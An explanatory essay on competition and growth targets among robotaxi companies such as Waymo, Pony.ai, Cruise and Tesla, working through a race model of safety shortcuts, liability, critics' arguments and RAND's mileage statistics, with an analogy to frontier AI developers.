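# Competition and growth targets in the robotaxi industry, and what they suggest about racing among AI developers

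## Robotaxis, the companies and who pays for them

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself, with nobody at the wheel, and carries paying passengers within a set area. Companies in the United States and China have competed since about 2016 to turn such cars into a taxi service. The work takes years and costs a great deal before it earns much, so the people running these programmes have been under pressure from rivals, and from investors and parent companies who wanted to see progress. Several programmes also had serious incidents. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and there was a robotaxi outage in Wuhan.

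The history of robotaxis matters outside the car industry because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), also compete to release a technology whose failures are hard to foresee. Robotaxi companies have competed in public for a decade, and anyone can check their crash reports, permits and accounts.

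### How a robotaxi works

Most robotaxis carry three kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and shape, which the software needs for traffic lights, signs and brake lights. Radar measures distance and speed from the echoes of radio waves, and it keeps working in rain and fog. Lidar measures distance by timing how long pulses of laser light take to bounce back, and combines many of these measurements into a three-dimensional picture of the street. Tesla is the exception among the large companies and relies on cameras.

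The software repeats the same sequence many times a second. It locates the car, usually by comparing sensor data with a stored map. It detects nearby objects, labels them (cyclist, van, traffic cone) and predicts where each moving one will go in the next few seconds. A planning program then compares possible paths and selects one, and a control program turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. For example, when the software correctly labels a cyclist coming up behind a parked van, it can predict a swerve into the lane, and the planner will slow the car or leave room. A wrong label will probably lead to a wrong prediction, and then even a good planner is working from bad information. Some companies now train one large neural network to do several of these steps together, but the steps are still useful for locating an error.

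Engineers train this software partly on recorded driving and partly in simulation. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the Chinese company's stock exchange announcement of its third-quarter results, describes its method. Initial training gives the software basic driving skill. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the software goes through simulated traffic situations repeatedly and adjusts to the outcomes, to learn to handle rare dangers that human driving data does not cover. Baidu, the Chinese internet company that owns the Apollo Go robotaxi service, launched a new simulator in November 2026. ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026), in *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, reported Baidu's claim that it can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, about what one test car covers on real roads in three years. Simulation can save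 a company time and money, but a simulated kilometre is weaker evidence than a real one because a simulator can only produce situations that its own model of the world allows.

When the software cannot settle on a path, for example at a blocked road, a person in an operations centre looks at the camera images and suggests what to do. Usually this person only advises and the software keeps driving, because a delay on the mobile network would make remote steering dangerous. "Driverless" therefore means that no employee is in the car, though remote staff may still be helping. Their cost also grows with the fleet. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* lists remote operators among the things that Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American service, must add as it expands.

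### From safety driver to paid rides

A robotaxi programme normally starts in simulation and on closed tracks. It then moves to public roads with a safety driver, an employee in the car who watches the system and must take over when it errs. Uber called this person a "vehicle operator", and Tesla calls an employee in the passenger seat a "safety monitor". A disengagement occurs when the system hands control to the safety driver or the safety driver takes over. Engineers study disengagements, change the software and test again.

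The company eventually removes the safety driver. Early trips without one typically carry nobody, or only employees. The company then opens rides to invited members of the public, and later to anyone with the app. Charging fares is a separate step, which a company may take while an employee is still aboard.

Two programmes under way in Europe give an idea of the time between stages. Baidu's Apollo Go cars began trials in the London borough of Brent on 28 July 2026 with safety staff inside. Baidu and its American partner, the ride-hailing company Lyft, want to run the cars without onboard drivers and open them to the public in 2027 if regulators agree, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). In Zagreb, Pony.ai opened a ride-hailing service in April 2026 and by September was carrying invited passengers in fully driverless cars. Its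 cars there had covered just over 200,000 kilometres by the end of October.

That is enough driving to expose clumsy manoeuvres and common faults, but far too little to settle whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, because Americans drive about 130 million kilometres for every road death. Pony.ai can also draw on its far longer experience in China. But for any company, somebody has to decide whether to remove the safety driver before there is direct evidence on the worst outcomes, which arrives only after the cars have driven enormous distances.

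The decision to remove the employee from the car is also a financial one. With an employee aboard, a robotaxi costs about as much in wages as an ordinary taxi, and the company also pays for sensors, computers and engineers. The company has no viable business until the employee leaves the car. This decision is therefore an obvious place to look for any effect of outside pressure on safety.

US states issue most permits for testing and for carrying passengers. Two federal agencies do much of their work after something has gone wrong. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and investigates vehicle defects. Its investigations can lead to a software recall, which is a formal notice of a safety defect that the company fixes by updating the cars' software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot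 impose them.

### Who pays

Pony.ai is a good company to start with because it has no rich parent company and its accounts are public. It began offering rides in Guangzhou in 2018. 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), a profile on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that in 2022, when investors were pulling out of self-driving cars, the chief executive, Peng Jun, emailed all staff that the company's first goal was to "survive". A large reorganisation followed the next day. The profile puts robotaxi revenue at about $9.0 million in 2022 and $7.3 million in 2024, when it was less than a tenth of the total. Self-driving trucks brought in $40.4 million in 2024, and licensing and related work another $27.4 million. Six years after its first robotaxi rides, the company still relied on trucks, licensing and investors for most of its money.

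Business has improved since then, but Pony.ai still loses money. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $44.6 million, up 75 percent from a year earlier, and an operating loss of $68.7 million. In Guangzhou and Shenzhen each car now brings in more than it costs to run, not counting head-office research, launches in new cities and expansion abroad. Pony.ai says insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025, and credits its safety record. WeRide, its closest Chinese rival, is in a similar position. *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026), published on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), gives WeRide's third-quarter revenue as 322 million yuan and its research spending as 465 million, compared with 299 million and 400 million for Pony.ai.

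Chinese companies reduce their costs by getting others to own the cars. In Manchester, for example, Pony.ai will supply the technology, Verne will manage the fleet, and Uber will find the passengers (Global Times, *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*, 2026). The arrangement spreads the cost, but it also makes fleet growth a source of income as well as a sign of progress. Pony.ai earns money when it delivers a car to a partner, which is largely why its product sales grew by 124.5 percent in the first nine months of 2026, while its service revenue grew by 66 percent. If partners order fewer cars, those sales fall, and so do the licence fees and shares of fares that should follow.

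Other robotaxi developers face different pressures from their owners. Alphabet, which also owns Google, can cover Waymo's losses from its advertising income for a long time, although Waymo also arranged $5 billion of debt in September 2026 to pay for expansion. Apollo Go is part of Baidu, which had revenue of 30.8 billion yuan in the third quarter. General Motors had to weigh Cruise against its ordinary business of making cars, and eventually stopped funding it. Uber ran its own unit while the whole company was losing money. Tesla sells cars, but many of its shareholders bought the stock because of the robotaxis it has promised. These facts show who was in a position to ask for results, but not that money changed a particular safety decision.

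| Company | Entry | Owner | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009, as a Google project | Alphabet, with outside investors | Driverless service in 15 US metropolitan areas |
| Uber's own unit | 2015 | Uber | Sold to Aurora, a self-driving company, in a deal of December 2020; Uber now offers rides in other companies' robotaxis |
| Cruise | 2013; General Motors bought it in 2016 | General Motors | Closed as a robotaxi business after General Motors ended funding in December 2024 |
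| Tesla | June 2025, first rides in Austin | Listed carmaker | Driverless service in parts of Texas |
| Apollo Go | 2020, first public rides | Baidu | China's largest operator, expanding abroad |
| Pony.ai | Founded 2016; rides from 2018 | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Paid driverless rides in China, trials in Europe; loss-making |
| WeRide | Founded 2017; rides from 2019 | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Service in China and the Middle East; loss-making |

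### The industry in late 2026

The leader is the competitor nearest to safe driverless service at a given time, and a laggard is a competitor well behind. Waymo is the leader in the United States. In October 2026 it had between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas and was preparing to enter about a dozen more, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Counts vary a little with the definition of a city. After Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 cities, while *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) put it at 13 metropolitan areas.

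Most of the cars are in three cities. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger reproduced, put more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, about two thirds of the fleet. Houston and Orlando had just over 50 each, and San Antonio and Denver a few dozen, so a company can add a city to its list with very few cars.

Ride numbers are harder to find, except in California, where operators report to the state regulator. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, its busiest month so far in the state. But Hubbard (2026) points out in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drove had no passenger aboard. Empty miles wear out the cars and bring in no fares, so even the leader is still some way from making a profit on rides.

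Tesla's robotaxis cover a much smaller area than Waymo's. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five markets. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, puts that at about the size of Tesla's entire Houston zone. Amazon's Zoox is also carrying passengers, and Uber has partnered with a series of self-driving companies, according to InsideEVs' June article *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026).

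Among the Chinese companies, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and WeRide had more than 2,300 on 31 October, including those abroad. Over 90 percent of WeRide's robotaxi revenue came from outside China. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reported that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. Its city count may be looser than Waymo's, since Apollo Go is still testing its cars in London and Hong Kong.

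All these companies are working towards growth targets, meaning stated goals for revenue, fleet size, cities or launch dates that come from the company, its parent or its investors. Pony.ai's published targets are 3,500 robotaxis and 20 cities by the end of 2026, with robotaxi revenue for the year at 3.5 times the 2025 level. To meet the fleet target it had to add 732 cars in three months. The news site Semafor, citing people familiar with Waymo's plans, reported a goal of 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Investors have also heard much larger numbers, such as Goldman Sachs's April 2026 forecast that the world's fleet would grow from about 7,000 cars in 2025 to about a million in 2030. Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide together had only about 9,000 in the autumn of 2026.

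### Three questions

Pressure of this kind may lead a company to take safety shortcuts, meaning that it removes, weakens or skips a test, safeguard or check that it had used or had been advised to use. Many people expect competition to produce shortcuts through race dynamics, in which each competitor spends less on safety than it would alone because it fears losing to the others. Company papers and crash investigations can establish that a company had a target and that it took a shortcut. Whether it took the shortcut because of the target nearly always has to be inferred, and the inference is much stronger when emails or testimony connect the two than when one simply came before the other.

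Uber and Cruise no longer develop robotaxis. This looks like the market's punishment for taking shortcuts, but a company can also fail because it ran out of money or its technology was behind. Any penalty would also have to come early enough to make other companies more careful.

Does the answer also apply to frontier AI developers? They too spend heavily before making a profit and watch one another closely, but their products are not confined to a mapped area, as robotaxis are in Phoenix.

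## The view that competition makes developers cut safety

Competition can lead two careful companies to test less than either would like, so this view does not depend on anyone being reckless.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in 2013 as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and in 2016 in the journal *AI and Society*. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they also offer the model for other technological races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

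### The race model

Each team in the model has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a safe win by a rival at 1 − e, where e is "enmity" and ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

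Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can just win by going down to s − Δ, because that cancels the leader's advantage. Winning this way is worth s − Δ to the laggard, since that is its chance of success. Standing aside is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard values that success at 1 − e. So the laggard will cut its safety and win whenever

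s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can make the same calculation. The highest level of safety it can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake is s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can choose s = 0.4 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader tried s = 0.5, the laggard could win at s = 0.3, which is better than the payoff of 0.25 it would get by standing aside. With e = 1, the leader has to go down to s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The laggard loses whether e is 0.5 or 1, but the leader takes most of its risks because the laggard is there. With a lead of 0.5 and e = 0.5, the leader could take every precaution.

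The paper also covers races with more teams and less information. In these, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means that skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

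| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the danger rises because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

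According to the paper's abstract, the danger also grows, less intuitively, as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, and the two-team column fits that. But the body of the paper adds that public information can be safer than private when µ and e are both low. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.2, the formulas give a 35 percent chance of disaster when everyone's capability is public and 72 percent when each team knows only its own. The risk is lower with public information because a leader that can see it is well ahead has no need to cut safety, whereas a weak team that cannot see its rival's capability cuts safety in case the rival is close.

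Robotaxi companies are closest to the bottom row of the table. They can count one another's cars, cities and (in California) rides, but they cannot see how well a rival's software handles rare dangers.

### Liability, regulation and the value of being first

The model does not include customers, courts or regulators, which in most industries make an unsafe product expensive for the company that sells it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, compare AI companies with drug companies. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. The three think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market have made drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect AI companies to underinvest in safety where those forces are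 weak, and most of the conditions they describe also apply to robotaxis.

Customers can reward a safe company only if they can tell which company is safe. A passenger cannot judge how safe the software is by riding in the car, and Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, say the industry needs hundreds of millions more miles of driving before it can know whether robotaxis save lives. The company may not know how safe its software is either, and Askell and colleagues point out that an overconfident developer will skip precautions without realizing it.

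Many of the people at risk are not customers. The victims in Tempe and San Francisco were pedestrians, who had not chosen which company's cars they met. Liability law can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, and insurers then charge it regular premiums based on that risk. Pony.ai's falling premiums suggest that this works to some extent. But no company can pay out more than it owns, so a small one may give too little weight to an accident big enough to bankrupt it.

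This condition fits into the race model, although Armstrong and colleagues do not work through the case. Suppose that outsiders bear half the harm from a disaster, so each company values a disaster at 0.5 instead of 0. Keep the lead at 0.2 and the value of a rival's safe win at 0.5. The laggard then has nothing to lose by gambling, because a disaster leaves it no worse off than a rival's safe win. The leader can therefore set s no higher than 0.2, as if e were 1. In the model, reducing a company's losses from accidents has the same effect as making rivalry fiercer. A regulator may be unable to reduce the rivalry, but it can make companies bear more of the harm from accidents.

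The United States regulates robotaxis more lightly than drugs, since no federal agency has to approve the software before a car carries passengers. Yoshida and Koopman complain that companies can expand in secrecy and answer for safety only after a dramatic incident. "Secrecy" is too strong a word for California, where companies file reports on their rides.

Competition may also weaken safety rules, an effect the model does not consider. In April 2025 the US government reduced the crash data that companies must send to NHTSA. Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here's Why That Matters* quotes the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, presenting the change as part of "an innovation race with China". Waymo has used similar language. The Washington Times (2026) reported that its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February, "We are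 locked in a race with Chinese companies". His remark shows that critics are not the only people who describe a race, though it does not show that Waymo cut safety.

The value of being first is the least settled of the conditions. Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages of being first, such as patents, scarce staff and data, and customers who find switching inconvenient. They concede that coming second is often better, because a late entrant can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are clear. They expect little racing at the expense of safety where the advantage of being first is weak. They add that a race may have no finish line, in which case companies compete to stay ahead for as long as the gaps between them are small.

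People disagree about how much of the robotaxi market the winner will take. Meyer, a Volkswagen executive, told Fortune (2025) that "We don't believe it will be a winner-takes-all market" and predicted that communities would insist on competing services. Volkswagen had an interest in this view, since it was well behind Waymo and about to build at least 10,000 robotaxis. The law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) treats domination by one company as a real danger. It recommends open entry, a ban on contracts that lock in customers or partners, and a single point of access to competing networks. In the race model, these measures would lower e by making second place worth having, which reduces the incentive to cut safety, but they would also bring in more rivals, which increases it.

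### Koopman and Cummings on robotaxis

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, makes the fullest case against the industry. His main statement of it is *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022), an adapted excerpt from one of his books. He starts with the companies' usual argument that an unsafe company has no long-term business and will therefore look after safety unprompted. Koopman accepts this for a company that plans to run robotaxis for decades, but he doubts that most of them plan that far ahead.

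Koopman argues that venture capital can commit a company to producing something in about five years, which has so far been far too short. To raise more money, the company needs to show progress, and the most visible progress is removing the safety driver. Founders or investors who plan to sell the company or list its shares may leave safety to whoever comes next. He also thinks the sums at stake are so large that they would test anybody. "One has to assume that outcomes will align with incentives," he writes. In July 2023, he made the same argument to a House committee, describing "significant incentives for companies to cut corners on safety" (Koopman, 2023, *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*).

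In a later essay, *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, Koopman observes that when a company cuts a corner, any recall may not come until after the next funding round. A manager who needs that round to keep the company alive will weigh a certain deadline against a possible penalty. Koopman also says that many people in the industry sincerely believe in safety, and that no company could put it above everything, since hardly anyone would pay $1,000 for a ride slightly safer than a $20 one. He asks companies to meet a minimum level of safety that cities, passengers and other road users can accept, and lets them trade extra safety against profit after that. By this standard, a company that could have spent more on safety has not necessarily cut a corner.

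Koopman argues in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that competitive pressure continues after launch. He expects each tenfold increase in a fleet to turn a new set of rare situations into real problems. A thousand cars in California will encounter grass fires, which ten cars might never do. One Waymo car with a passenger aboard could not cope with a road closed by a grass fire, and a police officer had to get in and move it. Koopman thinks companies expand anyway because they are busy meeting performance targets and want others to see them as still in the race. Police, firefighters and other drivers have to deal with the resulting problems, and the company rarely compensates them.

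Events in the summer of 2026 fit this description fairly well. In June, Waymo recalled 3,900 robotaxis after some of them drove into closed construction zones on freeways. In July, the head of NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. In August, The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* concluded that companies were expanding faster than they were fixing the problems. But Waymo also suspended all its freeway rides while it updated the software and brought them back gradually, which a company that put growth above everything else would not have done.

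Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, reaches a similar conclusion but puts more weight on regulation. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that without enough regulation and clear industry standards, companies "will cut corners in order to get their products to market quickly". She explains that programming errors go unnoticed until a particular situation exposes them, so only long testing will find them, and a company in a hurry is most tempted to cut that testing. She opposes a ban or even a pause, and wants regulators to limit where and how the cars operate.

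Cummings is blunter about individual companies. In an NPR story reposted by the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center (2024), which she directs, she said Cruise "just kept charging ahead" and that she and her colleagues had all expected it to have the worst accident. NPR published this after the accident, so hindsight may have influenced her account of the forecast, which is hard to check. In an early 2025 podcast, the Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, she said that Waymo was under intense pressure from Alphabet to stop losing money and that it writes its press releases mainly to persuade Alphabet's executives. She cited no documents for this. She proposes changing companies' financial incentives, for example with a $5,000 fine each time a car nearly runs over a pedestrian at a junction where a city has installed a camera.

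The pressure Koopman and Cummings describe comes only partly from competition. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, pressure comes from a rival close behind. In Koopman's account, much of it comes from investors with a deadline, and in Cummings's account of Waymo, from a parent company. A company with no rivals could face both of these. Pressure from funders and pressure from rivals often go together, since investors grow impatient when a competitor launches first. But a large lead should let a company relax if the pressure comes from rivals, while it may not help at all if the pressure comes from funders.

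### What the model predicts for robotaxis

To apply the model, let c be how well a company's software drives, and let s be the testing, staff and backup systems it pays for, including how long it keeps safety drivers. The more a company would earn by winning, compared with coming second, the closer e is to 1.

On this view, safety shortcuts should be most common where leads are small, rivals are many and the prize is large. Pony.ai and WeRide have fleets of similar size, while no American competitor has a fleet close to the size of Waymo's. If fleet size is a fair guide to capability, which is doubtful, the two Chinese companies should face more pressure from each other than Waymo faces from anyone. Shortcuts should also become more common when a new company enters and less common when one leaves, as Cruise did. Because the laggard can threaten the leader only by being less safe, it should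 also take more risk. The obvious test is to compare Tesla's safety record with Waymo's.

Some of the model's assumptions fit robotaxis badly. The model has one race with one winner, whereas robotaxi companies compete city by city and several can survive. Its teams choose a level of safety once, but a real company can remove its safety drivers and put them back a week later. A disaster in the model is equally bad for everyone, whereas a robotaxi crash usually hurts the company that caused it more than its competitors. In the model, cutting safety always improves a team's chances of winning, but removing safety drivers early does not improve a company's software, and if its cars plainly cannot cope, it gains a few months of publicity at most. The larger µ is in this business, the less companies gain from shortcuts and the less corner-cutting there is for the model to explain.

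It would count against the view if a leading company delayed launches or added safeguards as a rival closed in, or if companies in a crowded market kept safeguards that regulators did not require. Shortcuts at companies with no close rival and no pressing deadline would suggest another cause. Koopman himself offers a possible one, which is that some founders from research or consumer software honestly believe a car is safe once they have removed the bugs. Such founders would take the same risks even if they had no competitors. Internal records showing that managers dropped a safeguard for technical reasons and never discussed the schedule would also count against the view.

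Evidence for this view is much harder to find than it looks, because nearly every robotaxi company has had rivals and growth targets for its whole existence. Any shortcut will therefore coincide with a target, whether or not the target caused it. Changes within one company are better evidence. If managers removed a safeguard soon after a rival launched or a deadline was moved earlier, and restored it when the pressure eased, competition would be a good explanation even without a written admission.

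## The views that careless firms lose and that delay costs lives

Rivalry could also make robotaxi companies more careful. After a driverless car crashes, the crash makes the news, regulators can withdraw the company's permit, and passengers can switch to a competitor. If these penalties are heavy enough, a company that neglects safety falls behind. Some people agree that competition makes companies hurry but think this is mostly good, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

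### Careless companies lose

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses self-driving cars as its example of competition rewarding safety. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture and expands cautiously, and it has the best safety results of the four companies compared. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Critics have often accused Tesla of testing unfinished software on its customers, and Uber's unit had a "notoriously lax safety culture". When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Uber had been forced to sell its unit, Cruise was about to close, and Waymo was ahead. They think "these correlations are causal" because losing its licence did much to put Cruise behind Waymo, and safety played a part in Uber's failure.

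They contrast cars with social media. When a car hits someone, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, so social media companies face few consequences for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the market to manage this alone. They call races to the bottom on safety "extremely common" in history, citing American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early aviation. They think these races ended because regulation made companies bear the cost of accidents, as Askell and colleagues argue about drug companies. In self-driving, they give regulators a "small but helpful role", mainly through the threat of taking away a licence. They agree with Koopman and Cummings that unregulated companies would cut corners, but they disagree about whether light regulation is enough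 to stop them.

Waymo gives a similar account of its own success. In December 2023, after a year with more than 700,000 driverless trips, Waymo (2023) wrote that "We couldn’t have hit that milestone without putting safety front and center". Waymo has an interest in believing this, so stronger support comes from a study of driverless crashes by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) says that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

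Uber's penalty was severe, but it came after the harm, so it could protect people only by deterring other companies. It did not prevent the Cruise crash five years later.

The penalty also depends heavily on luck. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings lists crashes that she blames on faulty software, including one in October 2021 in which a driverless Pony.ai car hit a sign. Pony.ai is now one of the largest robotaxi companies in the world, but it might not be if the car had also hit a person. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A careless company whose cars killed people five times as often should expect about 0.11 deaths over its first 2 million miles, which gives it a 90 percent chance of killing nobody. A manager who needs to raise money within two years could take that risk and would usually escape the penalty.

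The comparison of four companies also doesn't show why Waymo did well. Waymo started six years before Uber and had a parent rich enough to wait. That wealth may explain both its caution and its survival, though money cannot be the whole explanation, since Cruise had General Motors behind it. A company that took more risks and prospered would be better evidence against the view that careless firms lose, and Tesla may turn out to be one. Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much Tesla's attitude to safety would hurt it, and by late 2026 Tesla was running driverless cars in parts of Texas.

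Even showing that Cruise's cars drove worse than Waymo's is difficult. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of driverless crashes serious enough that an ordinary person might have called the police. They judged the robotaxi to be the main cause, or possibly the main cause, in 9 of Cruise's 41 crashes (22 percent) and 10 of Waymo's 64 (16 percent). With so few crashes, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers could not compare crashes per mile because only Waymo published the mileage they needed.

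Passengers probably do the least to enforce caution, because they notice a slow trip but not a slightly riskier one. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025), Waymo's cars had a reputation for being too polite and have since begun to drive more assertively in cities such as San Francisco. Assertive driving may be safe, but passengers who choose an app by speed and price do not reward the most careful company.

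### Delay costs lives

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, pointed out that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, two researchers at the American policy research institute, tried to answer him in *The Enemy of Good*, published in 2017.

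In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves compared two policies. One lets companies sell self-driving cars once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The other makes companies wait until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer. Which policy saves more lives depends on when each kind of car would arrive, how quickly people would adopt it and how quickly it would improve. Nobody knew any of these, so Kalra and Groves ran their model on 500 scenarios.

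Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the report's finding that over 15 years, the early start saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and hundreds of thousands in some. Over 30 years, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best the two policies came out about equal, and in some scenarios waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

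Cars that are 10 percent safer cannot save half a million people by themselves, and most of the benefit depends on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are in wide use. A rough calculation illustrates this, using round numbers that are not RAND's. Suppose human drivers would kill 35,000 people a year, and cars that are 10 percent safer take over a fifth of all driving. Those cars would prevent 700 deaths a year, or 7,000 over a ten-year head start. If the early start also means that cars that are 90 percent safer arrive five years sooner and take over half of all driving, they would prevent 15,750 deaths a year, or nearly 79,000 over the five years.

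The assumption is reasonable, since real streets produce situations that engineers would never think to simulate. But a robotaxi company can collect the same experience with a safety driver aboard, although it will learn more slowly because wages limit how many cars it can run that way. The case for removing the safety driver early is therefore weaker than the case for putting cars on the road early.

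Waymo cites RAND's work to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology. In March 2026 it also estimated that its cars, which were driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing a serious-injury crash about every eight days. If that is right, stopping the service for three months would mean about 11 more such crashes. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon quoted by eWeek, compares the situation to a medical trial, which doctors stop early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. But Waymo chooses which streets its cars drive on and analyses its own results, whereas a trial assigns treatment at random and usually has independent experts advise on when to stop.

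People who favour fast deployment also complain that the public judges machines more harshly than human drivers. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* begins with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treated the dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as programmed, but some asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came in faster than staff could answer, cars stood waiting at junctions, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Few of the roughly one hundred deaths on American roads on an average day lead to a hearing.

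Whether or not this reaction is fair, an early launch saves lives only if the early crashes do not set the whole industry back. *Driving across the uncanny valley*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, describes missed deadlines and delays that came mostly from a few well-known deaths. All but one of those deaths involved Tesla's driver-assistance system, which is a different product from a robotaxi. In the rough calculation above, a backlash that delayed the industry by five years would cancel the whole gain from improving sooner.

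The two arguments conflict over how strongly to react to a single crash. Uber and Cruise suffered heavily because the public and regulators reacted strongly to single crashes. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. That standard would protect good companies from panic, but it would also let a careless company keep operating for longer, because it takes a great many miles to show that a car is dangerous.

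### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safer

In RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), published a year before *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. For human drivers F is 1.09 in 100 million. Cars that are exactly as dangerous as human drivers have a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of covering n miles without a death. This chance shrinks as n grows, and once it is down to 5 percent, a clean record supports the claim with 95 percent confidence. So

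(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the minimum distance, roughly 275 million miles, which assumes no deaths. With one death, the same standard requires about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate it to within 20 percent, a company would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. The hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

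*The Enemy of Good* proposes letting cars on the road when they are 10 percent safer than people, so somebody has to be able to recognise such a car. The method in *Driving to Safety* can be turned to this question. If H is the human death rate and λ the car's, the distance needed to show with 95 percent confidence that λ is lower is roughly

n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))².

With H at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and λ at 0.981, n is about 22 billion miles. Driving that far at Waymo's March 2026 pace would take more than a century. Kalra worked on both RAND studies, which together give regulators a sensible threshold, but no company can prove by test driving that it has reached it.

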